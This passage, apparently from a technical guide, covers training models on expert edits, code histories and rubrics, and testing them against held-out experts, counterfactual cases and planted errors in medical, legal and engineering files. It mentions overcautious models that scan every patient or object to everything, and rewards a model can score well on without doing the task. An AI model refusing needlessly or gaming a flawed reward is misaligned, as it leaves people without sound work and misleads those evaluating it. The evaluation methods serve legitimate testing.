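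Second readings are the closest match to the comparisons a developer would pay experts to make, provided the second radiologist has not seen the first report. Some breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settle disagreements. Without the third opinion or a biopsy, a disagreement shows that one of the two readings is wrong, but not which one.

Appeals are hard to use as evidence of the quality of legal work. Appeal courts often defer to the trial judge on questions of fact, so they may uphold a ruling that they would not have made themselves. A reversal on a point of law is better evidence that the ruling was wrong, but only on that point. It also doesn't measure the quality of the lawyers' work, since the side that lost may have written the better brief.

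The developer can often look up the reason for a code change or change order. If a reviewer wrote "crashes on empty input", the rejected code and the corrected version make a good comparison. Change-order forms usually have a field for the reason, so the developer can keep the changes that fixed a fault and set aside those that followed a price rise.

Text that nobody changed is weaker evidence, as with the AI-drafted notes that doctors signed unedited.

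Where the reason is missing, a developer can have a language model supply one. Singh, Saikia and colleagues (2025), in *JEDA*, did this for clinical orders such as blood tests and X-rays. They gave GPT-5 the transcript of each consultation and the orders the clinician had signed. GPT-5 picked out the passages that seemed to justify each order and wrote a short explanation, which produced about 320,000 training pairs for a system that suggests orders during a conversation. A plausible explanation is good enough for that purpose but not for deciding whether a revision was an improvement, because GPT-5 could probably write an equally convincing explanation for a needless scan.

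### A contract clause before and after revision

In this invented example, a law firm represents a supplier of machine parts. An associate drafts a clause limiting what the supplier would owe if something went wrong.

> Version A: The Supplier's liability for breach of this agreement will not exceed the fees paid in the previous 12 months.

A partner revises it before anyone outside the firm sees it.

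> Version B: The Supplier's total liability in connection with this agreement, including for negligence, will not exceed the fees paid in the previous 12 months.

After several weeks of negotiation, the supplier and its customer sign a third version.

> Version C: The Supplier's total liability in connection with this agreement, including for negligence, will not exceed three times the fees paid in the previous 12 months.

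| Possible conclusion | Do the three versions support it? |
|---|---|
| B is a better opening draft for the supplier than A | Yes. The partner had the same client and the same facts, and A may leave claims for negligence without a limit |
| C is better for the supplier than B | No. The supplier could now owe three times as much |
| C is better for the customer than B | Yes, on this point |
| C was better for the supplier than losing the deal | Probably, since the supplier signed |

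A developer who assumes that the latest version is the best would label C as better than B. After training on many such pairs, a model acting for suppliers could offer three times the fees in its first draft, before the customer has asked for anything.

Even in the good comparison, if the partner had also changed "will not" to "shall not", training on the pair would reward that wording along with the protection against negligence claims. The developer therefore needs to know who made each change, for which client and at what stage. An archive that keeps only the first draft and the signed contract lacks this information.

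### Turning edits into training data

Research on learning from edits has mostly studied a simpler situation, in which someone asks a model for a draft and corrects it before using it. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a developer can use one correction in several ways. The corrected text is a demonstration, and pairing it with the original draft makes a comparison. The amount of editing also gives a penalty for the draft, which they measure as the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the draft into the corrected text.

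The number of tokens changed in an edit is a crude measure of quality. Correcting a dose from 500 milligrams to 50 may change a single token, while rewriting a polite closing paragraph may change 30.

Misra and colleagues worked out when each use of the data should succeed. Fine-tuning on corrected text depends on how thoroughly people edit. If users have at least a 20% chance of turning any given draft into the ideal text, this method is guaranteed to close only 20% of the gap between the model's drafts and ideal ones. In the worst case, the rest of the gap remains however much data the developer collects, because the model is learning from partly corrected work. Comparisons avoid this problem because the corrected text only has to be better than the draft, but the data must cover the kinds of answer the model might give.

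Treating edits as comparisons also assumes that if an ideal writer would produce text B three times as often as text A, editors change A into B three times as often as they change B into A. This assumption seems reasonable when people correct drafts for their own use, but it fails in a negotiation, where the customer's lawyer raises the limit on liability however well the supplier's lawyer drafted it.

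In the experiments, a language model played the user and edited summaries and emails to fit a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A thorough user applied every preference, while a partial user applied only some each time. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user, then tested the trained models on 200 new tasks with a thorough user. The table gives the average amount of editing as a fraction of the answer's length, so lower is better.

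| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuning and comparisons together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

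As the theory predicts, fine-tuning on summaries worked much better when the edits were thorough. Training on comparisons alone gave the best results on emails, but it made the model worse on summaries with thorough edits. Models trained on comparisons tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, even though the researchers cut off the worst of the repetition. No method was best in every setting, so a developer should probably train several models and test them. Misra and colleagues did not test learning from the cost, which is hard to implement.

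The simulated users edited only to satisfy their own preferences, and they faced no opponents, new facts or lawsuits. The theory also assumes that a model wrote the draft. AI-drafted clinical notes that doctors corrected fit this description well, but a law firm's older archive fits less well because associates wrote the drafts.

A developer can also turn edits into a written description of what the editor wants. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) call this framework PRELUDE and their method for it CIPHER in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. After each substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it. For a new task, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier tasks, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the model's instructions, without changing the model itself.

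Across 200 tasks with a simulated user, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. People also preferred its summaries to those of the best competing method in 73.3% of a small set of comparisons. But when the researchers inferred one general preference from early edits and applied it to every later summary, the user edited about 35% more than with no learning. A firm that turned one partner's edits to bond contracts into a rule for all its documents might have the same problem.

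These descriptions are useful because a person can correct them. For example, a law firm partner could delete "says 'shall not' instead of 'will not'" and keep "limits liability for negligence as well as for breach".

### Learning from software histories

Software archives allow training on a much larger scale. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) collected public GitHub activity from 2015 to August 2024. It copied 4.6 million projects and, after filtering, kept about 11 million accepted code changes. Training used changes that fixed a reported bug. The model received the bug report and the relevant files, reasoned about the problem and proposed a fix. A proposal in the wrong format scored −1, and any other proposal scored from 0 to 1 according to how closely its text matched the fix the project had accepted.

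Each model received the files that needed changing and had one attempt at each of 500 real bugs. The trained model fixed 34.8%, while a model fine-tuned on data built from the same accepted changes fixed 29.6%. The original model fixed only 5.4%, largely because it seldom used the right format. With 500 attempts per bug and automatic tests to help choose among them, the trained model reached 41.0%, a strong result in early 2025 for a model of its size.

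Training the model to work towards an accepted fix also raised its score on one mathematics test from 63.2% to 73.7%, although part of that gain came from following the required answer format. Fine-tuning it to copy worked solutions lowered the score to 54.0%. The first method seems to have taught the model more general reasoning than the second did.

The reward measures how closely the model's code matches the text of the accepted fix, but similar code can do opposite things. The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both texts. If the accepted fix contains the line `if n > 0:` and the model writes `if n < 0:`, that line scores about 0.89 even though it tests for negative numbers instead of positive ones.

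| Proposed line | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `if n > 0:` | Correct | 1.00 |
| `if n < 0:` | Wrong, because it reverses the test | 0.89 |
| `if 0 < n:` | Correct, and equivalent to the accepted line | 0.56 |

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage equivalent solutions. They also tried rewarding only exact matches, but the model almost never produced one, so it had little to learn from.

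The reward does not use the judgments that set software archives apart. The researchers discarded every change that a project had not accepted and scored proposals only against the final version, so the model learned nothing from reviewers' objections. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that predicts whether a project will accept a change. A model trained that way can learn from rejections, but it will also learn to predict rejections unrelated to quality.

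Running a model's code is usually a better check than comparing its text with the recorded solution. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes DeepSWE, a system rewarded only for verified completion of the task. A developer with good automatic tests can take realistic problems from the archive and use the tests to check solutions, but contracts and treatment plans have no such test.

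### Criteria written from a reference answer

For work that a program can't check, a developer can turn a good answer into a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 20,000 medical questions.

1. A language model reads the question and a reference answer, then writes a list of criteria (7.5 on average). It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
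2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A third model checks each answer against the criteria.
4. Training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

One version of the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. In another version, which did better overall, the judge reads all the criteria and gives the answer a single mark out of 10.

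To compare sources of criteria, the researchers trained the same small model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from a judge with no criteria or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Marks from a judge who compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
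| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Expert answers were much more useful as a source of criteria than as demonstrations. Using criteria has an advantage on HealthBench, however, because the test scores answers against physicians' criteria. Criteria may not work as well in every field, since the rubrics in the legal study described earlier were a poor guide to quality. The importance labels may also be unnecessary, as the model scored 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them in a separate test.

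Criteria can come from revisions too. The partner's change to the liability clause becomes the criterion "limits liability for negligence as well as for breach". This keeps the legal point and leaves out the wording, while the comparison between versions A and B could not separate the two.

### What physicians added

The ClinAlign project used physicians' votes and corrections, rather than records of expert work, to develop its criteria. The questions came from users of public chatbots, and language models wrote the answers. After physicians had voted on 7,034 pairs of answers, GPT-5.1 drafted a list of criteria for each pair from the question, both answers and the vote result. One physician suggested corrections and another checked the revised list, and they repeated this until they agreed. They accepted 75.3% of the lists in the first round, while 9.3% needed three rounds.

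The work cost about $2.16 per example, but that paid for only 5.4 minutes of physicians' time across all votes, corrections and checks, so some reviews must have been quick.

Lyu and colleagues then grouped the criteria by the urgency of the question, how much information was missing, whether the user was a professional, and the type of task. GPT-5.1 summarised the recurring points in each group, and physicians edited the summaries into 119 principles. For example, when a case needs an examination or a test, the model should state the limits of remote advice and avoid a definite diagnosis. A language model can turn the relevant principles into criteria for a new question without consulting a physician, and the researchers did this for another 16,872 questions.

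The table shows results for a small model on HealthBench, its hardest questions, and the safety and ethics part of another medical test.

| Source of the criteria | HealthBench | Hardest questions | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.6 | 5.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts that physicians revised | 51.0 | 22.9 | 81.7 |
| Principles, same questions | 51.1 | 24.4 | 80.7 |
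| Principles, with the extra questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 87.2 |

Most of the improvement on the hardest questions came before physicians revised the drafts, though the drafts themselves depended on physicians' votes. The revisions raised the overall HealthBench score by about 4 points but lowered the safety score by nearly as much. For a hospital with a limited budget, the principles look like the best use of physicians' time, because they did about as well as individually revised criteria and cost almost nothing to apply to new questions.

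In *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), medical professionals corrected criteria from Gemini 3 Pro in batches of 500. The corrected lists became examples for the next batch. Eventually 96.4% of the lists passed a strict expert review.

Geng and colleagues also designed ProMedical's scoring so that an answer's strengths can't offset a safety violation. The positive criteria can earn at most 1 + β points, and every violation subtracts at least that much, so even an otherwise perfect answer with one violation scores 0 or less. Under an ordinary rubric, which adds everything up, an answer with a dangerous dose can make up the lost points by being thorough and kind.

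This is sensible for a lethal dose, but it makes mistakes in the list of violations very damaging. If the list includes leaving out a warning that mainly protects the doctor, an excellent answer without the warning scores no better than a useless one with it.

### When the reference answer contains a bad habit

The main objection is that criteria taken from an expert's answer also include the expert's habits. In one published example from Gunjal and colleagues, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, then recommends about 150 in the first four hours as a cautious start. The rubric makes "about 150" an essential criterion. With the researchers' weights for the weighted sum, an answer that met every other criterion but gave a different dose would score 4.3 out of 5.3,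 or 0.81. It would get the same score whether that dose was reckless or another reasonable choice.

Criteria can also make a habit more common in the model than it was in the archive. Suppose 60% of a hospital's reference answers prescribe antibiotics for clean, shallow cuts, and nothing in the questions predicts which answers do. About 60% of the rubrics will reward the prescription. Even if the other 40% penalise it equally, the model gets the highest average reward by prescribing antibiotics every time. Fine-tuning on the reference answers would have left the rate at about 60%.

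Asking several independent experts helps if the habit is local to one hospital. Suppose 90% of the hospital's doctors prescribe the antibiotics, but only 10% of doctors elsewhere do. If the developer asks three outside doctors and keeps a criterion only when at least two of them support it, the criterion favoring antibiotics will be kept about 3% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). This majority vote fails when most doctors everywhere share the habit.

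A professional guideline or building code can sometimes correct a shared bad habit. The developer can give the document to the model that drafts the criteria, ask it to cite the passage behind each one, and have an expert check any criterion that lacks one. Experimental support for this is modest so far. When Geng and colleagues added authoritative medical sources to the drafting process, accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 83.6% to 84.3% in their most detailed set-up and fell slightly in their simplest one. They did not test whether the sources removed bad habits, and they warn that their method is harder to apply where guidelines are ambiguous.

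Automatic checks can do some of the work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes research in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

As with PARED, leaving a doubtful criterion out of the reward won't remove a habit the model has already learned. If a guideline settles the question, the developer should add a criterion that rewards not treating a clean, shallow cut with antibiotics. If outside experts disagree and no guideline applies, it is better to leave the criterion out and accept that the habit may remain.

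## Checking a model without comparisons or outcomes

A model may reproduce some of the bad habits recorded in the archive, whatever method the developer used to train it. The developer can check for them without asking experts to rank answers or waiting to learn what happened to the patients, clients or buildings. The usual first step is to compare the model's decisions with records it did not train on.

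### Agreement with held-out experts

Suppose a developer holds back the records of 200 patients with head injuries. The doctors scanned 40 of the patients. The model would also pick 40 for a scan, but the doctors scanned only 20 of those.

| | Doctor scanned | Doctor did not scan |
|---|---|---|
| Model would scan | 20 | 20 |
| Model would not scan | 20 | 140 |

The model and the doctors agree on 160 patients, so raw agreement is 80%. But if they had each picked a random fifth of the patients to scan, they would have agreed on 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

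Kappa estimates are very uncertain in small samples. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review*, a hospital committee reviewed the same deaths twice. Its two verdicts on the cause of an adverse event (harm from medical care) matched 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.5. But this comparison covered only nine cases, and the 95% confidence interval for kappa ran from 0 to 1.

It often helps to report agreement on each decision separately. Positive agreement is twice the number of patients whom both would scan, divided by the total number of scans the two would order. Here it is 40/80, or 50%. The same calculation for decisions not to scan gives a negative agreement of 87.5%, so most of the 80% overall agreement comes from patients who clearly didn't need a scan. *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients*, a Dutch study, reports 63.0% positive agreement and 75.4% negative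 agreement between reviewers on whether an adverse event had happened.

Disagreement among experts limits how high a model can score. Suppose that in every borderline case 80% of doctors would send the patient home and 20% would admit them. Two doctors picked at random agree 68% of the time. A model that sends everyone home agrees with a random doctor 80% of the time, and no model can score higher on these cases. It agrees with doctors more than they agree with each other only because it always gives the most common answer, which is no evidence that it is a better doctor.

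To estimate the ceiling, the developer can ask two outside experts to decide each case in a sample from the file alone. If a decision has two options and the experts agree on a share A of cases, the ceiling is at most

(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The ten physicians in the German study described earlier reached 84% agreement when marking answers. At that level, the ceiling would be about 91%. Information that the original doctor never wrote down can lower it further.

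### A rare and dangerous group

Overall agreement can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 patients with head injuries have a serious warning sign, such as a seizure after the blow. The table shows two invented models.

| Agreement with the experts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 960 ordinary patients | 746 (78%) | 710 (74%) |
| 40 patients with a warning sign | 4 (10%) | 40 (100%) |
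| All 1,000 patients | 750 (75%) | 750 (75%) |

Model A misses 36 of the 40 patients who most need a scan. Correcting all 36 errors would raise overall agreement only to 78.6%. A random test set of 200 patients would contain about eight with a warning sign, too few to judge reliably how the model performs on them. The developer should identify the groups for whom errors are dangerous before testing, collect extra cases from each, and report each group's results separately.

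### When the model is better than the experts

Agreement with the records becomes misleading once a model makes better decisions than the people who wrote them. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. Its "orchestrator" simulates a panel of doctors who decide what to ask and which test to order next (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*).

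*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test. The system starts with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. It then asks questions and orders tests. A "gatekeeper" answers from the full case, or makes up a realistic result if the case does not include one. Once the system gives its final diagnosis, a judge scores it from 1 to 5 against the known answer, with 4 or 5 counting as correct. The table gives the results from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

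| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Suppose Microsoft had instead scored MAI-DxO by how often it agreed with the physicians who had reference materials. On the complex cases, both could be right at most 36% of the time and make the same mistake at most 17% of the time, so they could agree at most 53% of the time. A perfect model would score 36%, while a model that copied all the physicians' answers, including their mistakes, would score 100%.

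Microsoft tested generalist physicians working alone, not specialist teams, so the gap with a well-staffed hospital may be smaller. The cases were also simulated, so the test did not show whether patients would do better. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a similar result, in which an OpenAI model got 67% of emergency diagnoses right or nearly right, compared with 55% for physicians. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* pointed out that the task in that study was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time.

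High agreement with the record shows that a model acts like the experts whose work was recorded, which is reassuring only if they were usually right. Low agreement could mean that the model is worse than they were or better. The developer can find out which by having outside experts judge each decision in a sample of the disagreements separately, without knowing whether it came from the model or the record.

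### Reviewing one answer at a time

Experts can judge whether a single decision was acceptable instead of ranking two. Much of the evidence on how reliably they do this comes from doctors who read the files of patients who had died and judged whether better care would have saved them.

In a 2001 study, Hayward and Hofer had doctors review 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, the doctors rated 6% of the deaths as probably or definitely preventable but did not all agree on which. In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) reanalysed those reviews along with 653 reviews of 191 deaths in England and Wales. Differences between the cases accounted for about 23% of the variation in ratings in the American data and 27% in the British.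 The rest came from some reviewers being stricter than others and from unexplained inconsistency, even though all the reviewers had training.

More reviews of the same case help. If one review has reliability ρ, the average of k reviews has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Reliability of one review | Reviews needed for 0.8 | Reviews needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 25 | 56 |
| 0.27 | 11 | 25 |
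| 0.35 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 9 |

These values cover most of the published range. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) later examined 23 studies and found kappas of 0.10 to 0.50 for single reviews of preventable deaths. They calculated that at a kappa of 0.35, a high-stakes decision about one case would need 8 to 17 reviews. The figure of 0.14 comes from *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*.

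Unreliable reviews also make rare faults look more common than they are. In each country, about 9% of individual reviews called a death probably or definitely preventable, but the share of deaths in that category fell below 1% when Manaseki-Holland and colleagues (2016) allowed for reviewers' inconsistency. The same could easily happen with a model's answers. Suppose 1% of the answers are unsafe, and a reviewer catches 70% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The reviewer would flag 5.65% of all answers, and only about one in eight of the flagged answers would be unsafe.

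Averaging does not remove a bias that the reviewers share. A critique in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) suggested that many of the reviewers in Hayward and Hofer's study had at least an unconscious wish to show that hospitals were safer than people claimed. Doctors who feel strongly about AI could be just as biased, which is another reason to hide who wrote each answer.

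Narrower questions seem to get more consistent answers. In the 2019 review, agreement was higher on whether care had harmed the patient (kappas of 0.21 to 0.76) than on whether the death was preventable. Reviewers in *Mortality review as a tool to assess the contribution of healthcare-associated infections* reached moderate to strong agreement on how much a hospital infection had contributed to a death. To call a death preventable, a reviewer has to imagine what would have happened with different care. A reviewer of a model's answer can avoid some of this guesswork if asked "Does this plan miss a reason for an urgent scan?" instead of "Is this plan acceptable?"

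### Hiding the result from reviewers

A developer who does know how a case ended should not tell the reviewers. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked people to rate other people's decisions after learning how they turned out. In one case, used again in the replication *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a 55-year-old man can have a heart operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. People's ratings of the decision depended on whether the operation succeeded, even though the decision was the same either way.

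Experienced doctors also make the mistake of judging a decision by its outcome. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors at a Dutch medical centre scored trainees' decisions in six short cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in a final sentence about what happened to the patient. On a 10-point scale where 5 or below is a fail, the average score was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one.

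*Using case vignettes* reports similar results from 191 doctors, most of them emergency physicians. In three of four cases, they rated the same care lower after a bad outcome. The exception was a headache case that the researchers wrote as an example of excellent care. Perhaps the outcome affects ratings less when the care is clearly good, though one case is weak evidence for this.

If several reviewers who don't know the outcome approve an answer, it is probably defensible by their profession's current standards. But they would also approve an answer that reflects a bad habit they share.

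### Changing one fact in a case

Reviewers see what a model decided, but the developer can learn something about why by changing one fact in a case and running the model again. Only some changes should alter the answer.

| Field | A change that should matter | A change that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The patient with a head injury takes a blood thinner | The patient is a baker instead of a bus driver |
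| Law | The client is the buyer instead of the seller | A different partner will read the memo |
| Engineering | The floor will hold library shelves instead of beds | A different colleague will check the calculation |

*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, October 2026) describes a large test of this kind. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center took real emergency records and paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, although only one of each pair later got worse. They asked AI models which patient to see first, then changed a single detail in the record and asked again. Across 221,556 tests, a stigmatising detail moved some high-risk patients down the queue.

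The liability check suggested earlier works the same way. A developer changes the expert's circumstances while keeping the client's needs fixed, and can extend the check to look for local habits.

- **Liability.** State that the patient cannot sue, or that the law firm recently lost a negligence case.
- **Payer.** Change the insurer from one that pays for each test to one that pays a fixed sum per patient, or change a law firm's hourly bill to a fixed fee.
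- **Site.** Put another hospital's or firm's name and note layout on the same case.

A model's answers often vary from one run to the next, so some will change by chance. The developer therefore checks whether they change mostly in one direction. Suppose the developer tests 200 pairs and the answer differs in 30. In 24 of these, the model orders a scan only when the patient can sue, and in the other six it orders one only when the patient cannot. If the right to sue made no difference, 24 or more of the 30 would fall in that direction in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests.

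A changed answer is sometimes justified. A small hospital may have no scanner at night, and a patient who has to pay for a test may reasonably refuse it. The developer should state such facts in both versions, so that the name of the site or insurer adds no useful information.

A model that has copied defensive habits can pass these tests, for instance by scanning every patient, but it will fail a test that varies the clinical facts. In the earlier example, where a missed bleed did 1,000 units of harm and a scan did 2, a scan was worth doing if the chance of a bleed was above 1 in 500. The developer can write versions of one case with risks from 1 in 50 down to 1 in 10,000 and find the point where the model stops ordering scans. If it never stops, it is overcautious, whether or not defensive habits are the cause.

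### Testing whether answers fit together

Two of a model's answers may contradict each other even when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this into a general test. The developer finds a relation P between inputs that guarantees a relation Q between the right answers. If the inputs satisfy P but the model's answers do not satisfy Q, at least one answer is wrong, although the test does not show which.

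| Relation between the inputs | What must hold for the answers |
|---|---|
| The load on a beam rises and nothing else changes | The required strength does not fall |
| A patient's kidneys get worse | The dose of a drug that the kidneys clear does not rise |
| The defendant has committed more crimes | Bail does not become more likely |

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, against the bail rule and found that it was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

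Fluri and colleagues' chess experiment is more relevant to models that outperform the experts they learned from. Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human and rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring the board shouldn't change the rating if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. In 200,000 such positions, the engine's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting the engine search eight times as many moves reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that repeatedly modified positions to make the contradictions worse found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A developer who tests only typical cases will probably miss many contradictions too.

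Consistency tests are easy to run because a program can generate the pairs and check the answers. But a model that recommends the same drug at the same dose for every patient is always consistent, so consistency is not evidence that the answers are correct.

### Planting errors

Professional files contain mistakes, and a model trained on them may have learned to assume that whatever a file says is correct. To test for this, a developer can add a known error to a clean file and see whether the model notices the error or relies on it.

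In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) did something similar with multiple-choice medical questions. They ran 11 configurations of models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original questions, then again with one false sentence added in support of a wrong option. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the models abandoned 51.5% of their originally correct answers.

| What the researchers added | Share of correct answers abandoned |
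|---|---|
| One false statement, average of all kinds | 51.5% |
| A false statement presented as a guideline or hospital document | 69.5% |
| An invented exception, such as a made-up reason not to give a drug | 64.1% |
| False statements for every wrong option and a true one for the right option | 18.7% |

Models that scored well on the original questions could still do badly when a false statement was added. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, scored highest without false statements (83.5%) but fell to 29.9% with one. GPT-5.4 started slightly lower, at 81.3%, and abandoned 36.1% of its correct answers.

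The planted sentences may have changed the right answer to some questions, but too few to explain a loss of half. A panel of clinicians, students and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions and judged that the original answer was still right in 84.3% of reviews. A fairer objection is that a doctor might also defer to a sentence attributed to a new guideline, since they could not look it up during the test. In practice, the best response would often be to question the claim, which a multiple-choice format does not allow.

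A developer should therefore plant errors in realistic files and let the model answer freely. The errors could include a dose ten times too high, a contract clause that refers to a section that does not exist, or a load in pounds where the rest of the sheet uses kilograms. The developer should also include clean copies of the files, because a model that objects to everything would catch every planted error. A pass shows that the model catches mistakes like the planted ones. Subtler errors require a separate test, as do errors that the whole profession makes, which the developer may not know to plant.

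### Checking against written rules

For some tests, a rule supplies the right answer. The developer turns each rule into a condition and a requirement, such as "if the patient had a seizure after the injury, order a scan", and finds cases that meet the condition. Asking a model what a guideline recommends, as in the blood pressure study described earlier, mainly tests its memory. A harder and more useful test is to give the model a patient's file without the guideline and check whether its plan follows the guideline. The developer must use the version of the rule in force on the date of the case and allow for valid exceptions, such as a patient who refuses.

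In law, a checker can look up every citation. The case or statute has to exist, support the point the model cites it for, and still be good law. Software can do most of the checking for existence by searching a legal database. A lawyer usually has to check the other two, and a model that has stopped inventing cases may still misdescribe real ones.

An engineer can recalculate a design. Suppose a model sizes a floor beam that spans 6 metres between simple supports and carries 10 kilonewtons per metre. The greatest bending moment is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span:

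10 × 6² / 8 = 45 kilonewton-metres

If the beam can carry a moment of 60 kilonewton-metres, the ratio of load to capacity is 0.75 and the design passes. But suppose the model overlooked a heavy wall on the drawings that adds 4 kilonewtons per metre. The true moment is 63, the ratio is 1.05, and the beam is overloaded. A program that only repeated the model's arithmetic would miss the error. The person recalculating should start from the drawings and calculate the loads before looking at the model's figures.

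Work can often conform to a rule without being good. A beam loaded to 20% of its capacity meets the strength requirement, but the client may be paying for far too much steel. Where a rule sets only a minimum, the developer needs a separate upper limit to catch overcautious designs.

### What zero failures means

A developer who finds no failures in a test will want to know how high the true failure rate could still be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

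(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

| Cases with no failures | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

The cases must be independent and drawn from the group in which the developer wants to use the model. Three hundred versions of ten patients are closer to ten independent cases than to 300. The bound also covers only the failures that reviewers detect. If they catch 70% of unsafe answers and find none in 300 cases, the bound is about 1.4%.

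### A worked test plan

Suppose a hospital wants to test a model that recommends whether to scan patients with head injuries. The hospital sets the following samples and pass marks before anyone sees the results.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with held-out doctors | 400 ordinary patients | No more than 5 percentage points below the estimated ceiling |
| Review of single answers | 300 patients with a warning sign, three outside reviewers each | No plan that two or more reviewers call unsafe |
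| Clinical facts that should matter | 300 pairs | The recommendation changes as the guideline requires in every pair |
| Liability, payer and site | 200 pairs for each | No clear tendency in one direction |
| Consistency | 1,000 pairs written by a program | No contradiction that would change a patient's care |
| Planted errors | 100 files with an error and 100 clean copies | At least 90 errors found, and at most 10 false alarms |
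| Written rules | 300 patients to whom a rule applies | No breach without a valid exception |

With 400 ordinary patients, the margin of error for agreement is about 4 or 5 percentage points either way. If 20 of the 200 answers change in the liability, payer and site tests, a split of 15 to 5 or worse, in either direction, would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so the hospital should investigate any split more uneven than that. If the model finds 90 of the 100 planted errors, its true detection rate is probably between 83% and 94%.

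Reviewing single answers takes the most effort. If 4% of patients with head injuries have a warning sign, the hospital has to search about 7,500 of their records to find 300 patients with one. At ten minutes each, 900 reviews take 150 hours and cost $18,750 at $125 an hour. If the reviewers find nothing unsafe, the hospital can be fairly confident that the model makes unsafe plans for fewer than about 1% of patients with a warning sign. If the hospital sees 400 such patients among 10,000 head injuries a year, that could still mean up to about four unsafe plans a year. The hospital has to decide whether that is acceptable and compare it with its doctors' rate, which it can estimate by having the same reviewers judge the doctors' plans mixed in with the model's.

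If the model fails, the developer will probably retrain it and try again, and repeated attempts weaken the guarantee. A model that is unsafe for 1% of these patients has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. If the developer tests ten such models, each on a new sample, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same 300 patients is worse, because the developer can correct the model for those patients without making it safer for others. The hospital should therefore keep a separate set of 300 patients that the developer never sees, and use it once, on the version it intends to put into service.

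## Checking a model against what happened afterwards

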